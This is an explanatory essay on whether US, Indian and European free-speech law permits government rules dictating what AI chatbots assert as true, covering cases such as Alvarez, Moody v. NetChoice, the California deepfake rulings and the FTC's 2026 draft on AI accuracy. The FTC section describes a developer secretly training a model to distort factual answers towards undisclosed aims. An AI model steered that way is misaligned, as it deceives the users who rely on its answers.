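# Constitutional limits on government rules about what AI models must treat as true

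## What rules on truth for AI models look like, and the tests they must pass

A truth mandate is a government rule that requires an AI model to assert, deny or suppress claims according to whether they count as true. Since 2023, China, India and the United States have each adopted or proposed such rules or similar ones. Lawyers disagree about whether courts that enforce a right to free speech could uphold them. Judges developed the tests those courts use long before chatbots existed, in cases about pamphlets, films, newspapers and picket lines.

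Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether poverty has fallen under the present government. Part of the answer is a number, but the rest depends on where one draws the poverty line, which survey one trusts, and how much credit a government deserves for a good harvest. The government's ministry says yes, but some outside economists think its survey misses people. A government that dislikes the chatbot's answer has four ways to change it.

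A law might forbid a claim, for example by barring models from saying that poverty rose, or from repeating anything about poverty that an official body has marked as false. India tried something close to this in 2023, though for social media posts, not chatbots. As Verfassungsblog's *Absolute Truths and Absolutist Control* (2024) recounts, a Fact Check Unit under the central government was to identify "fake, false or misleading" content about the government's own business, and platforms that kept such content up risked losing their protection from liability. The Bombay High Court struck the rule down in 2024.

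A rule on truth can require an AI model to make a claim, either by giving the official figure or by attaching an official notice to any other figure. China's rule is far broader. Article 4 of the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) obliges providers of public chatbots to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". This duty is not subject to effective constitutional review, because Chinese courts do not test rules against the constitution.

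A government can make neutrality a contract term: a ministry may refuse to buy any model that takes sides on questions like the one about poverty. Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump signed in July 2025, concerns such purchases. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three American digital-rights groups that firmly oppose federal rules on model output, concede that the order may well be lawful for models that the government itself buys.

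The government can also punish undisclosed steering as deception. The company may then train its chatbot to give whatever answer on poverty it likes, as long as customers know, but it may not sell the chatbot as a plain source of facts while tilting the answer towards an undisclosed political goal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business conduct in the United States, proposes this approach in its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

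These kinds of rules leave a developer with very different amounts of freedom. Under a ban, it cannot lawfully give the forbidden answer. Under a required claim, it may still be able to give another figure, but only with the official notice attached. If it refuses a contract term, it loses a customer. A deception rule, at least on paper, only requires it to make a disclosure.

Officials can also get what they want without a rule, by making threats or public demands, which lawyers call informal pressure. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, who work at the Future of Free Speech, a research centre at Vanderbilt University, cite the example of David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who accused the AI company Anthropic of building "woke AI". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly defended the company, although no law required him to respond.

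### Where an answer comes from

A chatbot generates its answer to a question about poverty from patterns in how people write, rather than retrieving a stored answer. The underlying model first learns these patterns by repeatedly predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation point out that, in the strictest technical sense, "accuracy" at this stage means matching the probabilities of the language in that text, which need not match the world. If the text contains far more ministry press releases than critical papers, the model may well end up sounding like the ministry.

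A model at this stage is not very useful and may not even stop generating text at the right point. In post-training, the developer trains it to answer questions, take turns in a conversation and keep to a certain manner. One common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare possible answers and mark the ones they prefer, and further training pushes the model towards those. Someone therefore has to decide whether a good answer on poverty should, for example, give the official figure alone, give two rival figures, or include a warning about surveys.

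The three groups conclude that no stage of the process is purely factual. That conclusion supports their case against the FTC's proposal, but their account of the technique is standard. Although human choices shape every answer, a particular answer can still be right or wrong, as the groups accept for individual facts. A developer can also train a model for honesty, so that it states what it has reason to believe, without anyone certifying that the belief is true.

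A system prompt and an output filter can also shape a trained model's answers. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the developer supplies before the user writes anything, for example to present the main competing views on political questions. The developer can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model. The output filter is separate software that checks the answer and can block or change it before the user sees it. Users can also influence the answer by adding their own instructions and sources or by rephrasing the question.

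A rule can apply at any of these points, and China's measures apply at most of them. Article 7 requires providers to improve the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of training data. Article 8 requires them to write clear rules for the people who label data by hand. Article 14 requires providers who discover illegal content to stop generating it and to correct the model through further training.

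Which point matters most depends on the mandate. A developer may need little more than a filter to obey a ban on one sentence about poverty. A filter helps little with neutrality, because thousands of answers can show a slant together even if none would break the rule by itself. To satisfy a neutrality clause, a developer has to change the system prompt or the post-training.

### The American tests

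The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". It binds only government, so a company doesn't violate anyone's constitutional rights by training its own model to avoid a subject, but a state might by ordering the company to do so. The amendment also leaves government largely free to choose what it says on its own behalf, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024), a guide for members of Congress.

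Courts first ask whether a rule regulates speech, and then whether that speech falls into one of a few unprotected categories. The American Civil Liberties Union's primer *First Amendment 101* (2026) lists obscenity and child pornography, defamation, fighting words, incitement, harassment and true threats; the Congressional Research Service also names fraud. Neither lists falsehood as a separate category. Defamation requires a false statement, but also publication to someone else, fault, and harm to a person's reputation.

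Whether a rule on protected speech is constitutional depends heavily on whether the rule is based on what the speaker is saying. In the ACLU's examples, a city that bans all protests after 11pm has a content-neutral rule. If it bans only political protests after 11pm, the rule is content-based. If it bans only Republican ones, it commits viewpoint discrimination, which means treating speech worse because of the opinion it expresses.

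In *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided 8–1 on 31 March 2026, the Supreme Court applied the idea of viewpoint discrimination to a professional's conversations with clients. Colorado had banned "conversion therapy" for minors. *The First Amendment in Therapy* explains that the law let counsellors affirm a client's identity in talk therapy but forbade them to try to change it, and that the Court held that this regulated speech by viewpoint. Writing for the majority, Justice Gorsuch called the First Amendment a shield against "any effort to enforce orthodoxy in thought or speech" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rules Against LGBTQ ‘Conversion Therapy’ Ban*, 2026).

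Courts presume that content-based and viewpoint-based rules are invalid. To overcome that presumption, the government must pass strict scrutiny by proving that the rule serves a compelling interest, is narrowly tailored to that interest, and is the least restrictive way to serve it. In *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on "indecent" commercial telephone messages. Protecting children was a compelling interest, but the ban also cut off adults, which was more than that purpose required. Governments rarely pass this test, and courts sometimes strike down viewpoint-based rules without applying it.

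Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets less protection. The government can restrict truthful advertising only if it has a substantial interest in doing so and the rule reasonably fits its aim. It can ban inherently misleading advertising outright.

A law is too vague if its wording doesn't tell ordinary people what it forbids, or if it lets officials enforce it as they please. The standard example is *Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971), where the Court struck down an ordinance against gathering on the sidewalk and behaving in a way "annoying to persons passing by". People differ in what annoys them, so the ordinance set no standard. *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) gives an example closer to arguments about truth, in which a ban on drugs "substantially similar" to controlled ones was too vague to apply to a substance because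 scientists had reached no consensus on whether it was similar.

Judges do not demand perfect clarity. They tolerate more vagueness in laws with civil penalties than in those with criminal ones, and a requirement that the offender acted knowingly can help save a loosely worded law. It is less settled how far a law can be saved by having some cases it clearly covers. In 2024 the Congressional Research Service stated the rule that someone challenging a whole law must show that it is vague in every application. By 2025 it was noting that the Supreme Court appeared to reject this rule in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), where the Court struck down a sentencing clause that might well have had some straightforward applications.

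A clear law can still be overbroad, meaning that it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech relative to what it may lawfully forbid. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Court struck down a federal ban on depictions of animal cruelty because its wording also covered ordinary hunting videos. A challenger can win on this ground even if the government could lawfully have punished that challenger, because the doctrine is meant to protect other people who might otherwise keep quiet.

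A prior restraint blocks speech before it occurs instead of punishing it afterwards. The classic example is the licensing system of 16th- and 17th-century England, under which the Crown controlled what people could print and who could print it. In the best-known American example, the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing a classified study of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court rejected the attempt in 1971. Prior restraints face a "heavy presumption" against their validity, but they are not always void. Maryland, for example, required a state board to approve films before cinemas could show them. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court demanded safeguards for such a system, including that the censor go promptly to court and prove its case.

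Compelled speech is speech that government forces a private person or company to utter or carry. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Court held that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering up the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on his licence plate. The most important exception for companies is that government may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its own goods or services, if the duty is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome.

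### India: a closed list of reasons

Article 19(1)(a) of the Indian Constitution gives all citizens the right "to freedom of speech and expression". Article 19(2) allows laws that place "reasonable restrictions" on this right on eight grounds: defamation, contempt of court, incitement to an offence, public order, decency or morality, state security, India's sovereignty and integrity, and its good relations with other countries. According to Verfassungsblog, the Supreme Court has consistently treated this list as exhaustive. Falsity is not one of the eight grounds, so when the state punishes a lie that defames someone or incites a riot, it has to rely on the defamation or the incitement.

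US courts will in principle consider any interest that a government puts forward and then ask whether it is compelling, but in India a rule can fail before a court weighs it if its purpose is not one of the eight permitted grounds. Section 66A of the Information Technology Act, for example, made it a crime to send online messages that were grossly offensive, or that the sender knew to be false and meant to annoy. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), India's Supreme Court struck the section down because its wording was vague and the government could not tie it to any of the eight grounds.

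A law that serves a listed ground must also be reasonable. Indian courts now judge this largely by proportionality, asking whether the restriction is suitable, necessary and balanced for its aim. In a 2020 case about the internet shutdown in Kashmir, the Supreme Court applied this test and held that the government could not suspend internet access indefinitely. India has no general presumption against prior restraint as strong as the American one, and in 1970 the Court upheld the censorship of films before their release.

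Article 14 separately forbids the state to deny any person equality before the law or the equal protection of the laws. Judges use it against groundless distinctions and plainly arbitrary rules. In 2018 the Supreme Court relied on it to strike down the crime of adultery, under which a husband's consent excused his wife's lover. Article 14 also covers non-citizens, which matters to a foreign AI company because Article 19(1)(a) protects only citizens.

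### Europe: three steps

The European Convention on Human Rights is a treaty that binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, a larger group than the European Union. Its Article 10 gives everyone freedom of expression, including the freedom "to receive and impart information and ideas without interference by public authority". The article's second paragraph says that these freedoms carry "duties and responsibilities", a phrase with no counterpart in the First Amendment. It also permits restrictions that meet three conditions, which the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg considers in order.

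To be prescribed by law, the restriction must have a legal basis, and people must be able to find the rule and foresee, to a reasonable degree, what it forbids. In *Hashman and Harrup v. the United Kingdom* (1999), English magistrates had ordered two hunt saboteurs "to be of good behaviour". The Court found the order too imprecise to count as law. Much of what Americans argue as vagueness belongs to this step.

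Next, the restriction must pursue a legitimate aim listed in Article 10: national security, territorial integrity, public safety, the prevention of disorder or crime, health, morals, the reputation or rights of others, confidential information, or the authority and impartiality of the judiciary. Truth is not on the list, but several of the aims are broad, and governments seldom fail this test. Russia failed it in *Bayev v. Russia* (2017), where the Court did not accept that a ban on "promoting" homosexuality to minors served to protect morals, health or the rights of others.

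Most cases are decided on whether the restriction is necessary in a democratic society. The state must show a pressing social need, give relevant and sufficient reasons, and keep the measure proportionate to its aim. In *Sunday Times v. the United Kingdom* (1979), an English court stopped the newspaper from publishing an article about thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, while claims against the manufacturer were pending. The Strasbourg court accepted that protecting the judiciary's authority was a legitimate aim but found the injunction unnecessary. It has never held that Article 10 rules out restraints before publication, though it examines them with particular care. The article also lets states license broadcasters and cinemas.

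| | United States | India | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | First Amendment | Articles 19(1)(a), 19(2) and 14 | Article 10 of the Convention |
| Permitted reasons for limiting speech | No list; a compelling interest if the rule is content-based | Eight grounds, a closed list | The aims in Article 10's second paragraph, some of them broad |
| Is falsity alone a listed reason? | Not among the unprotected categories | No | No |
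| Clarity | Fair notice, and limits on officials' discretion | Courts strike down vague restrictions | People must be able to foresee what the law forbids |
| Weighing | Strict scrutiny; a lighter test for advertising | Reasonableness, largely through proportionality | Pressing social need and proportionality |
| Stopping speech in advance | Heavy presumption against it | Allowed in some fields, such as film | Allowed, under particularly careful review |

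## The view that government may not decide what a model says is true

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then attorney general of Missouri, threatened to investigate OpenAI because ChatGPT had ranked Donald Trump lowest among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey called the answer "objectively" wrong, citing Trump's decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem, the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states, and Trump's Jewish relatives. Nobody disputes those facts, but whether they settle the ranking is a matter of judgement. Bailey nevertheless framed the ranking as a misrepresentation to consumers.

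No lawsuit followed, but the letter is the main example in *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech*, by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group. FIRE regards a model as a medium through which engineers and users express themselves, much as writers and directors do through theirs, so it considers an official who pressures a developer to change an answer to be censoring speech. FIRE also points out that Bailey had represented Missouri in a lawsuit accusing the Biden administration of pressing social media companies to take down posts about covid-19.

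*The Problem With Telling AI What to Think*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the same objection to a Colorado anti-discrimination law and, in milder terms, to the Trump White House's order on "woke AI". Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, written for the technology think tank TechFreedom, that conservatives and liberals should both recoil at the thought of their opponents dictating what AI can say.

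People who hold this view can also think that chatbots are often wrong and that many questions have a right answer. They worry about giving government the power to correct chatbots, because officials have a stake in many of the answers, as the ministry does when a user asks about poverty, and because whoever wins the next election inherits that power. The view assumes that a model's output is somebody's speech, which courts have not settled.

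### From the flag salute to the news feed

The case law behind this view begins with *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943). In 1942 West Virginia ordered pupils to salute the flag, and schools expelled Jehovah's Witnesses who refused on religious grounds. The Supreme Court had upheld a similar rule in 1940, but it struck this one down. Justice Jackson wrote that "no official, high or petty, can prescribe what shall be orthodox" in politics, religion or other matters of opinion. An order that chatbots call the government's poverty policy a success would conflict with *Barnette*, but an order that they give last year's unemployment rate correctly might not, because the rate isn't an opinion.

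*Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) extended the protection to editors. The *Herald* had attacked Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the Florida legislature, and refused to print his replies. A Florida law entitled him to free space as prominent as the attack. Its defenders argued that a handful of companies had come to control what people read, as some now argue about AI. The justices discussed this argument at length but unanimously struck the law down, because choosing what goes into a newspaper is the editors' job. They also expected the law to backfire, since editors might avoid a controversy rather than have to print a reply. If a state required an official notice on every contested answer about poverty, an AI developer could avoid the subject even more easily, by training its model to decline such questions.

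Unlike those two cases, *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) was about a lie. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, introduced himself at a public meeting as a retired marine who held the Medal of Honor, though he had never served. The Stolen Valor Act made it a federal crime to lie about military medals, with up to a year in prison if the lie concerned the Medal of Honor. Six of the nine justices voted to strike down the Act, but they did not agree on why.

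Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices, found no general exception to the First Amendment for false statements. He applied the strictest level of review, and the law failed because the government had not shown that it needed a criminal penalty to protect the honour of the medal. People had already ridiculed Alvarez, and the government could put a list of real recipients online. Kennedy's opinion still allowed the government to punish many kinds of falsehood, such as defamation, fraud, perjury, lies to federal officials, the impersonation of officials, and lies told to obtain money or a job.

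Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, used a less strict test, which asks whether a law harms speech out of proportion to its benefits. He thought that lies about easily verifiable facts contribute less to public debate and so deserve less protection. He voted to strike down this Act because it covered boasts at home or among friends, where a lie often does little damage, and he suggested that Congress might write a narrower one. Congress did so in 2013, and the crime now requires an intent to obtain money, property or some other tangible benefit.

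The justices were much closer on laws against false statements about history, the social sciences and similar subjects than the split in *Alvarez* suggests. Breyer wrote that such laws often call for strict scrutiny. Justice Alito, who would have upheld the Stolen Valor Act, agreed in his dissent that they are dangerous, even where most scholars are on one side. In those fields, he wrote, "it is perilous to permit the state to be the arbiter of truth". Claims about whether poverty fell, and who deserves the credit, belong to those fields. This agreement is probably the free-speech side's best evidence against truth mandates on politics, history or economics, because it does not depend on which *Alvarez* opinion one prefers.

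Lower courts soon applied the decision to election campaigns. Ohio had made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly spread a false statement about a candidate. Anyone could complain to a state elections commission, which held hearings on whether the statement was true and could refer the speaker to a prosecutor. In 2010 the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, planned a billboard accusing Congressman Steve Driehaus of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion. The accusation was based on his vote for President Obama's health-care law. Driehaus complained, the billboard company backed out, and a panel of the commission found probable cause that the group had broken the law. He then lost his seat and withdrew the complaint, so the commission never made a final ruling.

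The billboard never went up, although no one had proved it false and its truth depended on how one read a long insurance statute. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2016), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the law. The court found that the commission could not promise a ruling before election day and had no way to screen out frivolous complaints. The law also covered trivial falsehoods and companies that merely carried someone else's message. Two years earlier, the Eighth Circuit had rejected a Minnesota law against false claims about ballot questions. According to *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026), Minnesota had relied on "common sense" to show that such claims change votes, but the court wanted evidence.

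*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how the largest social media platforms could remove or demote posts. Texas defended its law as a way of restoring balance to platforms it considered biased, but Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that it is no job for government "to 'un-bias' what it thinks biased". The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) applies this reasoning to chatbots in its comments on the FTC's proposed policy on AI accuracy. It argues that developers exercise the kind of editorial judgement *Moody* protects when they select training material and set policies on what their models may answer.

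*Moody* is a less complete victory than its most quoted lines suggest. The Court did not strike down either law. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered, and Justice Alito dismissed the passages on news feeds as non-binding. Masnick (2026) reports in *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey* that five years after first ruling against Florida's law, the judge refused to rule for either side without a trial.

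### When the state sides with a profession

Governments that want to regulate answers about health or law can make a different argument. They already license doctors and lawyers and punish bad advice, so perhaps a state may also require a chatbot's answers to match what the profession regards as true. *Chiles v. Salazar*, the Supreme Court's 2026 decision on Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors, makes that argument harder to sustain. Colorado argued that it was regulating professional conduct that happened to consist of talking, but the Court rejected this, as *The First Amendment in Therapy* reports. If a state cannot make a licensed counsellor keep to its side of a dispute in conversation, it will have trouble making an unlicensed chatbot do so.

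The ruling's reach is much less clear. The Daily Signal's *What SCOTUS Ruled About Conversion Therapy in Chiles v. Salazar* notes that Justice Gorsuch called the question "a narrow one", and the decision covers only the law's application to talk therapy. According to CAFE's *SCOTUS Ruling Dooms Conversion Therapy Ban*, the justices left the lower court to apply strict scrutiny, which Colorado will probably fail. Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, feared that the reasoning might exempt treatment by talking from licensing and even malpractice suits. In the Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar*, a critic similarly objects that the Court treated words that are part of providing care as the expression of a viewpoint.

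Colorado's law took one side of a dispute. A rule that medical chatbots must endorse the prevailing view on a disputed treatment would have the same defect. A rule against misstating the maximum safe dose of paracetamol would still regulate speech by its content, but it is hard to say what viewpoint it would suppress.

### Election deepfakes

The most direct recent tests involve fake recordings of politicians. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a video, labelled as parody, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said such videos should be illegal, and in September he signed two bills. AB 2839 applied to people who distribute deceptive election media, and AB 2655 to large platforms that host them. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, says it filed suit minutes after the signing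 (*Kohls v. Bonta*, 2024). Judge John Mendez ruled against California on both laws in August 2025, but only one ruling concerns free speech.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839 on constitutional grounds. The law covered audio and video that would falsely appear authentic to a reasonable person and were "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects or falsely undermine confidence in an election. Any recipient could sue. The court's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025) treats the law as viewpoint discrimination because it prohibited fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one.

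California compared AB 2839 to defamation and fraud law. Mendez disagreed, because defamation law compensates people for harm to their reputations, whereas AB 2839 required only a likelihood of harm and also covered harm to "electoral prospects". Fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and was harmed as a result, and AB 2839 required neither. Mendez also found the harm clauses too vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders may please her supporters and repel everyone else, so nobody can say in advance whether it harms her. When he asked the state's lawyer whether the law covered the Harris video, the lawyer took no position.

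FIRE and TechFreedom doubt that protecting voters from political falsehood is even a legitimate aim, and they cite several reviews that found little effect of deepfakes on elections. Mendez, however, held that California had a compelling interest, partly because of robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary that imitated President Biden and told people not to vote. The law failed because California had not shown that less restrictive measures would be inadequate. The alternatives he listed as already in use included Community Notes, the crowd-sourced corrections on the platform X, and Grok, a chatbot. His injunction protects only the plaintiffs.

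The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked AB 2655 under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars states from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. AB 2655 treated platforms as publishers by requiring them to remove or label their users' deepfakes. The court's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) expressly does not decide the free-speech claims, and it covers only X and the video site Rumble. The ruling may be of little use to an AI developer, because the developer's own model writes the answer and it is doubtful that somebody else "provided" the information.

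California has appealed. According to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), the state has promised not to enforce AB 2655 against any online service, but the promise ends if the Ninth Circuit vacates the judgment. In the brief, filed in March 2026, lawyers for Rumble and several satirists ask the court to uphold the judgment under Section 230 and offer the First Amendment as a further ground. They also say that to check political truth, a platform would have to know what at least 866 candidates had or had not said in the 2026 elections.

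Other federal judges have reached similar conclusions. In January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park struck down a Hawaii law against distributing "materially deceptive media" in reckless disregard of the risk to a candidate. This law carried criminal penalties, according to Calvert (2026) in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*. Park objected that it required no actual harm and relied on "the value judgments and biases of the enforcement agency", as quoted by Fox News. In September 2026 a federal judge ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking Montana's election deepfake law, according to Hansen in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

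The states keep losing, but trial judges' rulings do not bind other courts, and these laws targeted people who use AI to fake a recording. None of them told a model what to assert. Truth was also easier to determine under these laws than it would be under most truth mandates, since a candidate either said the words or did not. AB 2839 failed mainly because it restricted too much speech when California had less restrictive options, and both judges also objected to the guesswork about harm. A state could fix some of these problems with a narrower statute, but a law on the truth about poverty would still raise the harder problem of deciding what is true.

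### Falsehoods the state may punish

The free-speech view has always accepted that the law may limit some lies. ICLE lists the exceptions that courts recognise: defamation, fraud, false light (a privacy claim over a misleading portrayal of someone), lies to government officials, perjury, impersonating an official, and speech that is part of another crime. Misleading advertising is another.

| Falsehood | What someone must prove besides falsity | Could a chatbot's answer fit? |
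|---|---|---|
| Defamation | Publication, harm to reputation, and fault: usually at least negligence, and for public figures knowledge or recklessness | Yes, if it concerns a real person, but the developer's fault is hard to show |
| Fraud | A material lie, told knowingly to make someone rely on it, with justified reliance and injury | Not an ordinary error; possibly a scam that someone runs with a model |
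| False light | Wide publicity, a highly offensive portrayal, and usually knowledge or recklessness | Seldom, because most chats are private |
| Perjury | An oath, a material statement and wilfulness | No; a model takes no oath |
| Lies to officials | A knowing, material lie about official business | Only where a person submits the text |
| Impersonating an official | A pretence of office, and acting in that role | Possibly, for a person who sets up a bot to do it |
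| Misleading advertising | A claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choice | Mainly the company's claims about its product |

Each of these items involves an identifiable injury to a reputation, to someone's money, or to the work of a court or an agency. Most also require a guilty state of mind, so that a person is not held liable for an honest mistake. Advertising is the main exception, since the FTC need not prove that a company meant to mislead. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court required a guilty state of mind in libel cases brought by public officials, reasoning that people who fear liability for every error will keep quiet about things that are true.

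If a chatbot tells a user that poverty rose when it fell, the answer meets almost none of these conditions. It doesn't defame anyone or take anyone's money, the model has no motive that a court could examine, and the people who trained it probably never saw the answer. If the chatbot adds that a named economist took bribes to hide the figures, that could be defamation, and the case against the developer would be stronger if the economist complained and the company left the falsehood in place. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* makes the same distinction and notes that it is also difficult to identify the speaker and to determine whether that person is legally "at fault".

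Existing law can therefore deal, though imperfectly, with some of the worst errors a model might make about particular people. It does not give the state a general power over accuracy. A truth mandate is usually an attempt to create that power, so most of the answers it covers fall outside every exception.

### The reply that Alvarez was a human liar

Defenders of regulation have a fair answer to much of this. Alvarez faced prison for lying about himself, and the Court tolerated his lie partly because people who fear prosecution speak less freely. That concern does not apply to a chatbot, which has no fear of prosecution. Salib (2024) goes further and argues that AI outputs belong in less protected categories of speech.

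Although a model cannot be frightened, the company that runs it can. A developer that faces a fine for every false answer on poverty will make the model vaguer or have it refuse to answer, and users will lose true answers along with false ones. *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (Sunstein, 2024) avoids granting rights to software. It argues that AI is not human, but that limits on it can raise serious First Amendment problems when they affect people who speak, write, listen or read.

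Regulators gain less from the fact that the Stolen Valor Act was a criminal law. A civil penalty may well count in a state's favour when a judge weighs the burden on speech, and judges tolerate more vagueness in civil laws. But *Sullivan* was a civil suit, and AB 2839 also relied on civil suits. A company may fear large damages more than a small fine.

The free-speech side's argument is weaker when it relies on its favourite remedy, more speech. Others can answer a lie told in a public meeting, but a chatbot's reply usually reaches one person, who may not know that anything needs answering. ICLE responds that users can compare rival chatbots, and that Google quickly revised its own chatbot after public criticism of its ideologically charged outputs. That worked because the outputs became public. A slight, consistent bias across thousands of private answers is much harder to notice, and users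 who like the bias have no reason to leave. Even so, a state has other ways to expose the bias, such as testing chatbots and publishing the results, and under strict scrutiny it would have to explain why those were not enough.

Breyer's concurrence in *Alvarez* leaves the biggest gap in this view. When no opinion has five votes, lower courts generally follow the narrowest ground that supports the result, and his concurrence may be that ground. If so, a rule confined to easily verifiable facts, outside the subjects where he feared censorship, would face his balancing test instead of strict scrutiny. A rule about voting procedure is the obvious candidate. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that a state may ban messages intended to mislead voters about how to vote. Mendez, while striking down AB 2839, suggested that California might instead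 target demonstrably false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting. *Alvarez* would give little protection to a company that set its chatbot to tell one party's supporters the wrong election day. If the chatbot gave the wrong date by mistake, *Mansky* would not settle the matter, because it addressed messages intended to mislead.

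## The view that hidden steering of a model deceives its customers

Misleading advertising is one of the falsehoods that government may punish, and the FTC wants to use that power against AI companies that secretly train their models to serve political aims. Under its theory, the government has to decide only whether a company misled customers about its chatbot, not whether, for example, poverty has fallen. Critics reply that the agency cannot decide whether a company broke a promise of accuracy without deciding whether the chatbot's answers are accurate.

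### From a failed moratorium to a draft statement

The proposal grew out of an effort to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, and an attempt to add one to a defence bill also failed. President Trump then pursued the same goal through an executive order, according to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026).

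Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI and set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. It also gave the FTC 90 days to explain when federal deception law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The order's main target was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination.

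The deadline passed in March 2026 without a statement. The FTC (2026) announced a draft on 1 July, after a 2–0 vote. The commission had no members from the opposing party, so, as Moriarty points out, nobody from that party could criticise the draft or vouch for it from inside the commission. The draft appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 7 July, and comments closed on 31 July.

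On 3 August, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) were still urging the FTC to withdraw the draft in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*. The official record still listed it as a proposal on 31 August 2026, the date of the latest information. There is no known final statement, lawsuit or enforcement action from the month after comments closed.

Even a final policy statement would only describe how the FTC interprets the law it already enforces. It would not be a law itself, so the FTC would still have to bring a case and prove deception. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) add that courts give such a statement only as much weight as its reasoning deserves.

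### The argument, step by step

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A 1983 FTC policy statement sets out a three-part test for deception: there must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead, it must be likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, and it must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. Free Press (2026), a media-policy group that opposes the draft, acknowledges that the FTC does not have to show that the company fooled any particular customer.

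The FTC begins by arguing that AI companies have told customers, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) lists some of the marketing the agency quotes. Anthropic calls its chatbot Claude "safe, accurate, and secure", and xAI calls Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion".

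The FTC also says that customers believe these promises. They ask chatbots about health, money and relationships, and more than 90% of the time they accept the answer without checking further. They reasonably expect the system to aim at the truth and have no reason to suspect a hidden ideological aim.

A company is therefore likely to deceive users if it steers its model, without telling them, towards aims they did not choose and would not expect. The main example, quoted in Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices". The developer's motive makes no difference, whether it wants profit or political influence or is only trying to obey a state law.

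Steering is not deceptive if the company discloses it, but the FTC sets a demanding standard for disclosure. The further a model departs from what people expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice has to be. A sentence in the terms of service is not enough, and neither is a single notice that later advertising contradicts. Several critics call this disclosure requirement compelled speech.

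Finally, the FTC concludes that federal law preempts a state law to the extent that the state law requires deception, because a state cannot require a company to break federal law.

The FTC exempts honest errors. A company is not in breach when its model invents a court case because of technical limits, although it could still deceive customers by understating how often this happens. The FTC also accepts that nobody expects a chatbot to produce content that is "clearly and unequivocally not protected by the First Amendment" (FTC footnote, quoted in ACLU 2026), so a company can block child sexual abuse material without announcing it.

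That exemption covers less than it may seem to, because much of what developers train their models to avoid, such as crude jokes or gory descriptions, is lawful speech. A company that restricts such material would have to rely on disclosure or argue that users expect some restraint from a commercial chatbot. They probably do, but PPC Land notes that the FTC never defines where routine safety training ends and ideological steering begins.

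### Why customers might need protection

Supporters of the proposal can point out that customers have little chance of detecting steering on their own. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, collects evidence on how heavily people rely on AI. According to Pew Research Center surveys, about half of American adults use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and 60% read the AI summaries in search results. People who see such a summary click on one of its sources only 1% of the time. In another study, participants found text by language models clearer than text by people and about as trustworthy.

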